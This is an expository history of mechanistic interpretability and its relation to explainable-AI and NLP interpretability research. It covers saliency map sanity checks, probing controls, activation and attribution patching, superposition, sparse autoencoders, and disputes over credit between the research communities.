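# Mechanistic interpretability and the academic NLP and explainable AI communities

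## Saliency maps, probes and the tests they faced before 2020

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, using their internal numbers to work out what they compute and how. By the time the name was coined in 2020, two academic communities had spent years on related problems. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) developed ways to explain AI systems' decisions, usually one at a time. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, studied what language models had learned about grammar and meaning. In the late 2010s, both communities discovered that some results that had seemed persuasive looked much the same when the network had learned nothing.

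A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. The results for a particular input are the layer's activations. The weights start random, and training adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit the training examples. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when some other number, such as a weight or an input pixel, changes slightly. An untrained network has the same layers as a trained one but still has its random weights, so comparing the two can help test claims about what the network learned in training.

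### What each community wanted to explain

Explainable AI grew out of worry about decisions that affect people. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that it aims to understand how a model behaves, correct its errors and biases, and give users grounds to trust its predictions. One of their motivating examples is COMPAS, a tool American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, which the news organisation ProPublica reported to be biased against Black defendants. Another is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In cases like these, a defendant, a doctor or an engineer looking for a bug may want to know why the system gave a particular answer for a particular input.

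The NLP researchers had a different question, which was more about the model in general than about any one output, and their audience was mostly other researchers. Older language systems used features that people had chosen, such as word endings or syntactic categories, and a researcher could at least in principle look up how much each one mattered. Neural networks did away with these hand-made features. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes much of the resulting work as an attempt to find out how the new systems capture the old linguistic concepts.

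This community got its own venue in October 2018, when Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Tal Linzen organised the BlackboxNLP workshop at a major NLP conference. They reported 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that the Association for Computational Linguistics, NLP's main society, gave interpretability a track at its own conference in 2020. They add that the two lines of work overlapped only a little. Interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which NLP researchers occasionally borrowed.

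### How a saliency map works

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it affects the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, and a function with two inputs is enough to show it:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient with respect to x₁ is w₁, and with respect to x₂ it is w₂. If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −0.5, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. The explanation is the pair of weights (3, −0.5), so different weights give a different explanation.

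An image classifier is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's coefficients. Drawing the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to each pixel, with large values as bright spots, shows where small changes would most affect that score.

Plain gradient maps look noisy, so researchers devised many variants to clean them up. Some multiply the gradient by the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as the gradient travels back through the layers, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Grad-CAM weights the activations of the last convolutional layer (a layer that scans an image for local patterns) by their gradients to produce a coarse heat map. Guided Grad-CAM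 multiplies that heat map by the Guided Backpropagation picture. Nobody had a correct map to compare any of these with, so people tended to judge them by eye.

### The sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing saliency methods by randomizing a trained network's weights and checking whether the map changed. If a method produces nearly the same map before and after, the map cannot explain what the network learned.

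"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) uses two tests. The first randomises a trained network's weights and compares the new map with the original. The cascading version resets the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, until the whole network is random, and compares the maps at each stage. Another version resets one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. The second test trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. These networks passed 95 percent accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels.

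The team ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photos, resetting it in 17 stages. They also ran both tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They measured similarity in four ways: the rank correlation of the signed pixel scores, the rank correlation of their absolute values, the structural similarity index (SSIM), and the correlation between histograms of local edge directions. They calibrated these measures by comparing real maps with noise, and found values close to zero.

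Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. In an appendix example, a network was trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same architecture with random weights. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several layers had been randomized, but the signed correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

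Adebayo and colleagues explained the failures by comparison with an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector involves no training and no model, but its output closely resembles some saliency maps. To see why, they analysed a tiny network with a single 3×3 filter, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The gradient is constant in a flat patch of sky, where neighbouring units behave alike, and changes at an outline, where the pattern of active units changes. Edges therefore show up even when the filter is random. Since the edges in a photograph usually belong to the object in it, a viewer who already knows that the picture shows a bird sees the bird's outline highlighted and takes it as the reason for the network's output.

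### Objections to the checks

Later work found several faults in these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had skewed the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well highlight it too. The two maps can therefore look alike without the method being at fault. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the right answer lies in only part of the image. In one, a network was given two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and was trained to identify the object from one fixed group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one. It passed the test on tasks like this, as did plain gradients.

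The type of data also matters. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that Integrated Gradients maps for a text classifier changed when they randomised its weights. For images, the method's final multiplication by the input copies the picture's structure into the map, whatever the weights are. When they left out that step, the image maps became sensitive to the weights too.

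Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how randomisation tests are scored. Noise is uncorrelated with everything, so a method that outputs noise gets nearly the best possible SSIM score, and plain gradients in deep networks do resemble noise. They also pointed out that resetting the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should mark the lake as irrelevant both before and after the reset. They also blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients. Several of this team had a stake in the outcome because they had invented layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that scores poorly when the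 weights are randomised, but their point about noise is mathematical and holds regardless.

These objections undermine the use of the test to rank methods. Binder and colleagues still accept it as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation at all, and Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map independent of the model is useless for explaining it. The argument about intact lower layers is also much weaker at the end of the cascade, when no trained layer remains, and Guided Backpropagation's maps had barely changed even then. The verdict on that method now looks too broad, since it depends on the task, but the rule that a result must be compared with what the same method gives on a random network has held up. Vision researchers still apply this rule to their own work. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) includes the layer-by-layer test for a newly designed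 image classifier. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which had attracted considerable scepticism by 2020.

### Probes and control tasks

The usual tool in NLP was the probe, a small classifier. A researcher freezes the weights of a trained language model, runs the model on text that linguists have annotated with parts of speech (noun, verb, adjective), and records the activations for each word. The probe then learns to predict the annotations from the activations alone. If it does well on new text, the researcher concludes that the model encodes parts of speech.

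But the probe is trained too, and it may have learned the task by itself. Zhang and Bowman showed at the first BlackboxNLP workshop that probes could predict parts of speech quite accurately from networks with random weights. They attributed this to word identity, which random layers preserve. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise a word can usually predict its part of speech.

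Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much of a probe's score might come from such memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 tags, and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always be tag 12. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them has memorised them. They then defined

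selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it on ELMo, a widely used language model of 2018. These are their part-of-speech results for its first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

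The large probe scores 97.3 percent on the real task, a tenth of a point more than the linear probe, which has far less capacity to memorise. The large probe can also learn 92.8 percent of an arbitrary labelling, so its score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did.

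Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo and an untrained network. A linear probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 96.6 on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 on an untrained network fed with ELMo's context-free word vectors. Its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that on ELMo the probe relied less on recognising words and more on something ELMo had learned. Accuracy alone could have led one to conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

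Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need baselines but objected to control tasks. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The ideal solver therefore only memorises, which makes the task very unlike language. The objection fairly limits how selectivity can be interpreted. Selectivity shows how easily a probe could have memorised the labels, but not how much of its accuracy comes from memorisation.

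### Present in the model, or used by it

Even when a probe correctly shows that a model's activations contain some information, the model may not use it. Belinkov and Glass cite a study of machine translation in which a classifier could read the correct tense from the model's internal vectors about 90 percent of the time, though only 79 percent of the translations had the tense right. They observed that most of this literature measured correlation rather than causation. An early exception, by Giulianelli and colleagues, won the best-paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop. They used a probe to read from a model's activations whether a subject was singular or plural, then nudged the activations in the direction that would have corrected the probe's mistakes. This improved the model's verb agreement.

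Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this kind of intervention into a general test: delete a property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its job. They worked on BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. A linear probe is trained for the property, and the activations are projected so that the directions the probe relied on disappear. A fresh probe then looks for whatever is left, and the cycle repeats until no linear probe beats guessing the commonest label. The cleaned activations go on to BERT's word-prediction step. Since any deletion may do harm, the control is to delete an equal number of random directions. The figures below are percentages for BERT's final layer, with the words visible in the input:

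| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Random directions deleted | Property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.34 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| End of phrase | 83.09 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |

A probe finds the ends of phrases with 83 percent accuracy, well above the 59 percent that guessing would give, yet deleting that information does not harm word prediction. Deleting part-of-speech information lowers word prediction accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowers it by fewer than five. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deleting the property hurt word prediction, although six is a small number for a correlation.

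The row for grammatical relations calls for more caution than Elazar and colleagues gave it. They list these relations among the properties that matter for word prediction, but the deletion removed 738 directions, nearly all that BERT has, and deleting as many random directions did almost as much damage. The phrase result is limited to the final layer. When the team hid the words and intervened earlier, phrase boundaries made some difference in the middle layers. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, as the team acknowledges. These limits do not justify the old inference that a model uses information because the information is present. A probe shows that information is available at some point in the network, but showing that the model relies on it requires an intervention.

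A parallel dispute concerned attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the other words when it processes one of them. The weights are easy to display, and many researchers took them to explain the model's answers. Jain and Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the answer depends on what one requires of an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model rather than only substitute other weights after training. The dispute was never clearly resolved. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) liken it to the earlier dispute over saliency maps in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a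 large survey of mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (the same Sarah Wiegreffe) observe that mechanistic researchers continued to present attention patterns as showing which parts of the input matter, though more often with causal checks.

Control tasks are still used. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds them for part-of-speech probes using Hewitt and Liang's method. Control tasks are less common in newer work that finds a "direction" in a model by subtracting its average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs random-label and random-direction controls on probes of this type, and says the older probing literature has "a discipline this subfield lacks".

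## A second community and the quarrel over credit

### From image classifiers to language models

The name "mechanistic interpretability" comes from research on image classifiers. Chris Olah, who coined it, recalls in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that a colleague at Google Brain, a deep-learning lab, once told him all interpretability research was "bullshit". In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah adds that saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject. Olah wanted a name that would make such sceptics look again. When he started OpenAI's interpretability team, he used the name for the team's goal of finding out how a network's weights map to algorithms.

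The name "mechanistic interpretability" became public through the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020 in the online journal Distill. The first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), proposed studying a network neuron by neuron and weight by weight. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, the researchers found a car detector whose weights make it respond to windows at the top of a patch and wheels at the bottom. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how the real one worked, and got similar behaviour. They argued that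 someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change, which was a more direct test than most saliency maps had faced.

The format was unusual too. Distill invited short exploratory articles on single circuits, with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, and ran the project through an open Slack channel.

Several of the researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models. They began a new series, the Transformer Circuits thread, in December 2021 (Wiegreffe, 2024). Its first report compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the turn to transformers caused the later quarrel over credit. Studying circuits was new in computer vision, but NLP researchers had been analysing neurons, attention and activations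 since about 2016, and the newcomers did not engage with them.

### Forums, grants and training programmes

Most people who took up the work after 2021 came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many were drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding how they work internally could reduce the danger. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which has trained newcomers since 2021, as an important way into the field. They also report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, gave millions in research grants. They name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute among the funders.

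Until mid-2023 these researchers shared most of their results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some were wary of journals because they feared that publishing would help others build more capable and dangerous systems, since knowing how a network works may help someone improve it. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2023 post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, "Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?", for this argument. Others in the community wanted more contact with academics.

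Because the two communities were separate, many NLP researchers did not know that the mechanistic interpretability community existed, and its members may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for lack of interest. Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's team and wrote a popular guide for newcomers, said that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, but added that he knew it much better than the wider field. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda writes that explainable AI researchers may care more about whether an explanation helps a user than about whether it is true to the computation.

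### Activation patching

Much of the later quarrel concerned whether the newcomers' methods were new. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether that activation carries some piece of information. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model predicts "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", it predicts "John". The researcher runs the model on the first sentence and stores the activations, then runs it on the second sentence with one activation replaced by its stored value, and measures how far the prediction moves back towards "Mary". Repeating this for every layer and word position shows that the information that determines the prediction starts at the repeated name and moves to the last word around layers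 7 and 8.

Jesse Vig and colleagues did essentially this in 2020 to study gender bias. They compared prompts such as "The nurse washed" and "The doctor washed", swapped the activations of single components, and measured how much each affected the choice between "her" and "his". Atticus Geiger and colleagues used the technique the same year in a BlackboxNLP paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe name these two papers as the first to apply it to neural networks.

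The newer community often credited the technique to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues on editing facts in language models. Nanda had learned it from that paper, under the name "causal tracing", and his guide credited the paper. This misattribution was odd because Meng's paper was also academic work, and Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher, co-authored both it and Vig's paper. The technique's many names probably added to the confusion. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" among them.

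The basic operation was therefore the same. The later work added variants, and path patching is probably the most important one for studying circuits. It changes only what one component passes to another, so it can test a single connection, while ordinary patching tests a whole component.

### Superposition

Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic and suggested that they arise from superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons so that it can store more features than it has neurons. The features then interfere with one another, but rare features are seldom present together. Nanda's guide gives an example in which two features share one direction, one as positive values and the other as negative. If each is independently present in 1 percent of inputs, the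 arrangement is useful about 2 percent of the time and fails 0.01 percent of the time, when both are present.

Neither the idea of superposition nor the word was entirely new. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a model. They called words with several meanings polysemous and described the embeddings of these words as superpositions. Barez and colleagues trace the more general idea that a network can spread a concept over many units to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986.

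The later work added evidence about how and when networks do this. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected only cars. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs, mixing two features it had already separated. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built small networks whose features they controlled. When the features were always present, a network stored only as many as it had dimensions. As the features became rarer, it stored more, up to five in a two-dimensional space.

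Superposition is also a narrower claim than "entanglement", an older term for representations that mix several factors together. If two neurons each respond to a mixture of two features, a change of axes may separate the features. But when two neurons represent three features, there are too few axes for each feature to have its own. The older literature on separating mixed representations is relevant to both cases, but superposition explains why the second is harder.

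### Sparse dictionaries

Superposition suggests a way to look for the hidden features, which is to rewrite an activation vector a as

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here the d's are directions in a learned dictionary, the f's measure how strongly each direction is present, and m is larger than the number of dimensions of a. For any one input, nearly all the f's should be zero. A sparse autoencoder computes the f's from a, adds up the directions weighted by the f's, and learns to approximate a using few directions. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry will then represent one feature.

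Barez and colleagues trace this approach to work on sparse coding from 1996 onwards. NLP researchers were also using it by 2018, when Anant Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, a method for producing sparse, interpretable word embeddings. Saphra and Wiegreffe list several other NLP papers on sparse representations. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and a separate team led by Hoagy Cunningham, applied sparse autoencoders to activations inside language models.

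The earlier work applied sparse coding to word embeddings, and the later work applied it to model activations. Older word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, whereas an activation depends on the surrounding text and feeds the next layer. A researcher can therefore change one dictionary entry and see how the model's behavior changes. This let researchers use an existing technique to study a new question.

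### Steering vectors

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. One precursor is the word-embedding arithmetic of 2013, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues came close to steering when they adjusted activations to improve verb agreement. Nishant Subramani and colleagues used the term "steering vectors" for language models in a 2022 paper at an NLP conference. Alex Turner and colleagues followed in 2023 with "activation addition", which they described in their title as steering "without optimization" because they did not have to train the vector. This made the method simpler, but the central operation was already in the NLP literature.

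### Induction heads

Not everything from the new community had such a close precedent. An attention head is one of the parallel units in a layer that move information between words. Anthropic's team found pairs of heads that continue repeated text. Suppose that "Harry Potter" appears early in a passage and "Harry" appears again later:

1. At "Potter", a head in an earlier layer looks back one word and records that the previous word was "Harry".
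2. At the second "Harry", a head in a later layer searches for a position with that record and finds "Potter".
3. The later head, called an induction head, raises the score of "Potter" as the next word.

This works for arbitrary pairs of words, so the model cannot just have memorized that "Potter" often follows "Harry". It needs two attention layers because the second head uses the first head's output. Nanda's guide reports induction heads in every examined model with more than one layer, up to at least 13 billion parameters (learned weights). Induction heads form during a short period of training in which the model's error drops unusually fast.

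NLP researchers had already catalogued individual attention heads that behaved predictably. Saphra and Wiegreffe readily point out precedents elsewhere, but they treat the work on interactions between pairs of heads as a real advance and say it excited the NLP community.

### Attribution patching, or the return of the gradient

Activation patching is slow because each replacement needs its own run of the model. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. While at Anthropic in early 2022, Nanda worked on a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the replacements at once.

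Let a be an activation in the run to be changed, a′ its value in the other run, and L the output score of interest. Patching measures L(a′) − L(a). If the change is small, a straight line approximates L near a:

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Subtracting L(a) from both sides gives the estimated effect of the patch:

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose an activation has two entries and L = a₁² − 2a₂. At a = (3, 1) the gradient is (6, −2). Patching in a′ = (3.1, 0.8) changes the entries by 0.1 and −0.2, so the estimate is 6 × 0.1 + (−2) × (−0.2) = 1.0. The true change is 1.01. If a′ is (5, 0.8) instead, the estimate is 12.4 and the true change is 16.4, because L curves further from the linear approximation over the larger step.

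Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimated that this would make patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster. He found the approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but poor for large ones.

This is a gradient attribution method, related to the saliency maps that Olah had wanted to move away from. If a is the input x and a′ is zero, the formula gives −x · ∂L/∂x, which is gradient-times-input with the sign reversed. Nanda discussed Integrated Gradients as related work and thanked Olah for suggesting gradient-based approximations. Kramár and colleagues also credit papers from 2016 and 2017 with the same expansion. Saphra and Wiegreffe are right that, by this point, avoiding saliency methods could no longer define the field.

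There is still an important difference from a saliency map, which is that anyone can run the actual patch and see whether the estimate was right. Nanda recommended doing this for the highest-scoring components. Kramár and colleagues did it systematically and found two ways in which the shortcut misses important components:

- **Saturation.** An attention weight close to its maximum barely responds to a small change, so its gradient is near zero, even if a full patch would change it a lot. Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model.
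- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect, through later layers, of −4.5. The total is 0.5. If the method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, the total shrinks to 0.05. They reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates.

Attribution patching soon appeared at BlackboxNLP, the older community's workshop. In a 2024 paper there, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used it to score the connections in a model and removed the least important ones. This recovered circuits better than the existing automated methods did.

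### The complaints and the replies

By 2023 mechanistic researchers were submitting more of their work to academic conferences, and NLP researchers were complaining publicly that it overlooked prior work. Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on controlling models through their internal representations, but said it failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in one post, apart from the part about autoencoders, had already appeared elsewhere, and that such omissions were not unusual. Michael Saxon put some of the blame on NLP's own publication rules, which made it harder for young researchers to publicise their work early.

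These remarks, collected by Saphra and Wiegreffe, are short social-media posts, and most do not specify which earlier result anticipated which later one. They show that people were annoyed, but they are weak evidence of how much work was duplicated. The precedents Saphra and Wiegreffe cite are better evidence. Both researchers belong to the older community, and some of the precedents are their own papers, but they received feedback from Olah and Nanda, among others.

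Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made a more detailed case in a 2023 forum post. He had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects rather than read much of the literature, and thought this advice was likely to create blind spots. He argued that work on polysemantic neurons and superposition repeated much of the research on entanglement, and that the new vocabulary had kept apart two groups working on the same problem. He also compared explaining a network by hand to program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, which is known to be very hard beyond small examples.

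Some readers praised the post, and one pointed to another possible duplication, between a safety lab's method for testing circuit hypotheses and Geiger's work on causal abstraction, which tests whether a simpler causal model faithfully summarises a network. Others objected, one arguing that reframing an old idea can be valuable in itself. Another thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the resemblance to program synthesis, and noted that solving toy problems has often led to theories that help with real ones.

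These objections have some force. The 2022 experiments on toy networks showed when a network would store more features than it had dimensions, which went beyond renaming entanglement. *Zoom In* had also acknowledged the research on disentangling representations, though only briefly. But even a paper with a valuable new framing should discuss the earlier one, because readers who know the earlier work can borrow its methods and avoid its mistakes, of which the probing literature had many.

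Citation practice did improve. Casper acknowledged that the 2022 superposition paper discussed related work much more thoroughly than the earlier articles had. In his post on attribution patching, Nanda named Vig's paper as the earliest example of patching he had seen. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) also cited Vig's paper when introducing the technique.

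Papers also needed to credit work from forums, and some did. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit a pseudonymous 2020 LessWrong post with the logit lens, a way of reading a model's provisional next-word prediction from its middle layers. Kramár and colleagues credit Nanda's blog for attribution patching. The complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are all about neglect of academic work, so they cannot show how often academics overlooked the forums.

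Researchers also had no agreed standard for citing earlier work in forum posts. In April 2024 Hendrycks and Zou objected that a post by Andy Arditi and colleagues did not mention their own closely related paper. Arditi's team had read the paper and judged it to be distinct. Another researcher replied that people should be free to post updates without a complete literature review. Hendrycks agreed, as long as they did not expect others to cite those posts.

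## What "mechanistic" came to mean as the communities met

### A panel and a workshop

The BlackboxNLP workshop of December 2023, in Singapore, closed with an hour-long panel discussion. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the organisers invited mechanistic researchers to take part, hoping to bring the two communities closer together. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the organisers, also used social media that year to ask mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP conferences. He thought that meeting at the same conferences would help the field grow even if people disagreed about methods. Neel Nanda conceded in the discussion that his community had begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences but had not made the same effort with specialised NLP conferences.

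The older workshop was open to this kind of work. Its 2023 proceedings list mechanistic interpretability among the topics the organisers wanted, and one of the two invited talks was titled "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning". Nanda had a paper there with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg on linear representations in sequence models. But most mechanistic researchers preferred machine-learning conferences or new workshops of their own.

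The organisers of a July 2024 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna announced it as the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability. That is fair if it means the first under that name at a major conference, but BlackboxNLP had met six times by then and covered much of the same ground. The organisers wrote on the workshop page (ICML, 2024) that a lot of the work was still happening in "relatively disparate circles", and that they wanted to bring together threads in industry and academia that used slightly different notation and terms. They described the split as one between industry and academia, and did not mention NLP interpretability as a field.

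The organisers, speakers and panellists came from both communities, however. The seven organisers included Nanda, from Google DeepMind; Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University; and Atticus Geiger, whose early paper on patching had appeared at BlackboxNLP. David Bau, Asma Ghandeharioun and Chris Olah gave talks. Saphra and Geiger sat on the panel with Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind.

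The workshop accepted 93 papers. First prize went to a study of the geometry of categories and hierarchies in language models, and second prize to a method for reading information out of activations. The other three papers that won a prize or an honourable mention examined the field's methods. One applied statistical tests to claims about circuits, one described problems with counterfactual interventions, and one used board-game models to measure progress with sparse dictionaries.

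The organisers also took up the complaint that mechanistic researchers worked on hand-picked toy tasks. They asked for cases where mechanistic interpretability wins a "fair fight" against strong alternatives, such as linear probes, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and representation engineering. Representation engineering is the approach in the Zou and Hendrycks paper that Belinkov had criticised. The organisers listed probes and representation engineering as alternatives to mechanistic interpretability, although both work on a model's activations and other people were already calling such work mechanistic.

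### Four meanings

In *Mechanistic?*, which they presented at BlackboxNLP in November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four things that people mean by "mechanistic interpretability":

- Narrow technical: research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a network's internals, including its weights or activations.
- Narrow cultural: any research by the mechanistic interpretability community.
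- Broad cultural: any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

A causal mechanism here is a function that turns some of a system's variables (the causes) into others (the effects). To count as mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, a study has to use causal methods to explain at least part of the path from input to output in terms of the network's intermediate representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect this with psychology research that found people prefer explanations that give the mechanism behind an event. Everyday explanations mention only the nearest causes, since the full causal history would be too long to be useful. Researchers can intervene anywhere in a neural network, so they are not limited to the nearest causes, but they still have to simplify. Causal abstraction lets them check whether the simpler account is faithful.

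Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they explain how a model given "ABABA" attends to what followed the earlier "A", but not how the model detects the repeating pattern or how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most early mechanistic work and that few people have adopted it.

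The broad technical sense grew out of how the community defined itself. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers compared their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, and the ICML organisers described reverse-engineering algorithms, "often by examining the weights and activations". Neither group specified which methods were acceptable. Reverse-engineering a network requires looking inside it, so people came to call any study of a network's internals mechanistic, whether or not it tested for causation. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this may have been inevitable. Wiegreffe (2023) was an early user of the broad sense, contrasting "mechanistic interpretability" with prompting and querying a model in an NLP workshop talk, *Two Views of LM Interpretability*.

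In the broad technical sense, much NLP research since 2016 was mechanistic. Yet people often did not call it that, and Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the name had come to depend on who did the work. They cite Nanda's guide for newcomers, in which Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the model-editing paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, which relies on that technique. Jacob Andreas wrote that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

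NLP researchers then took up the name too. Saphra and Wiegreffe give half-joking reasons: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza (some universities have student societies that discuss the subject over meals). Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech had observed that young researchers who had not yet started a PhD were the most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Much of the growth in interpretability was happening under that name, so using it was a way to take part. In their slides for the November talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe ask the audience to raise a hand for each community they identify with, and the last heading is "We are all mechanistic now".

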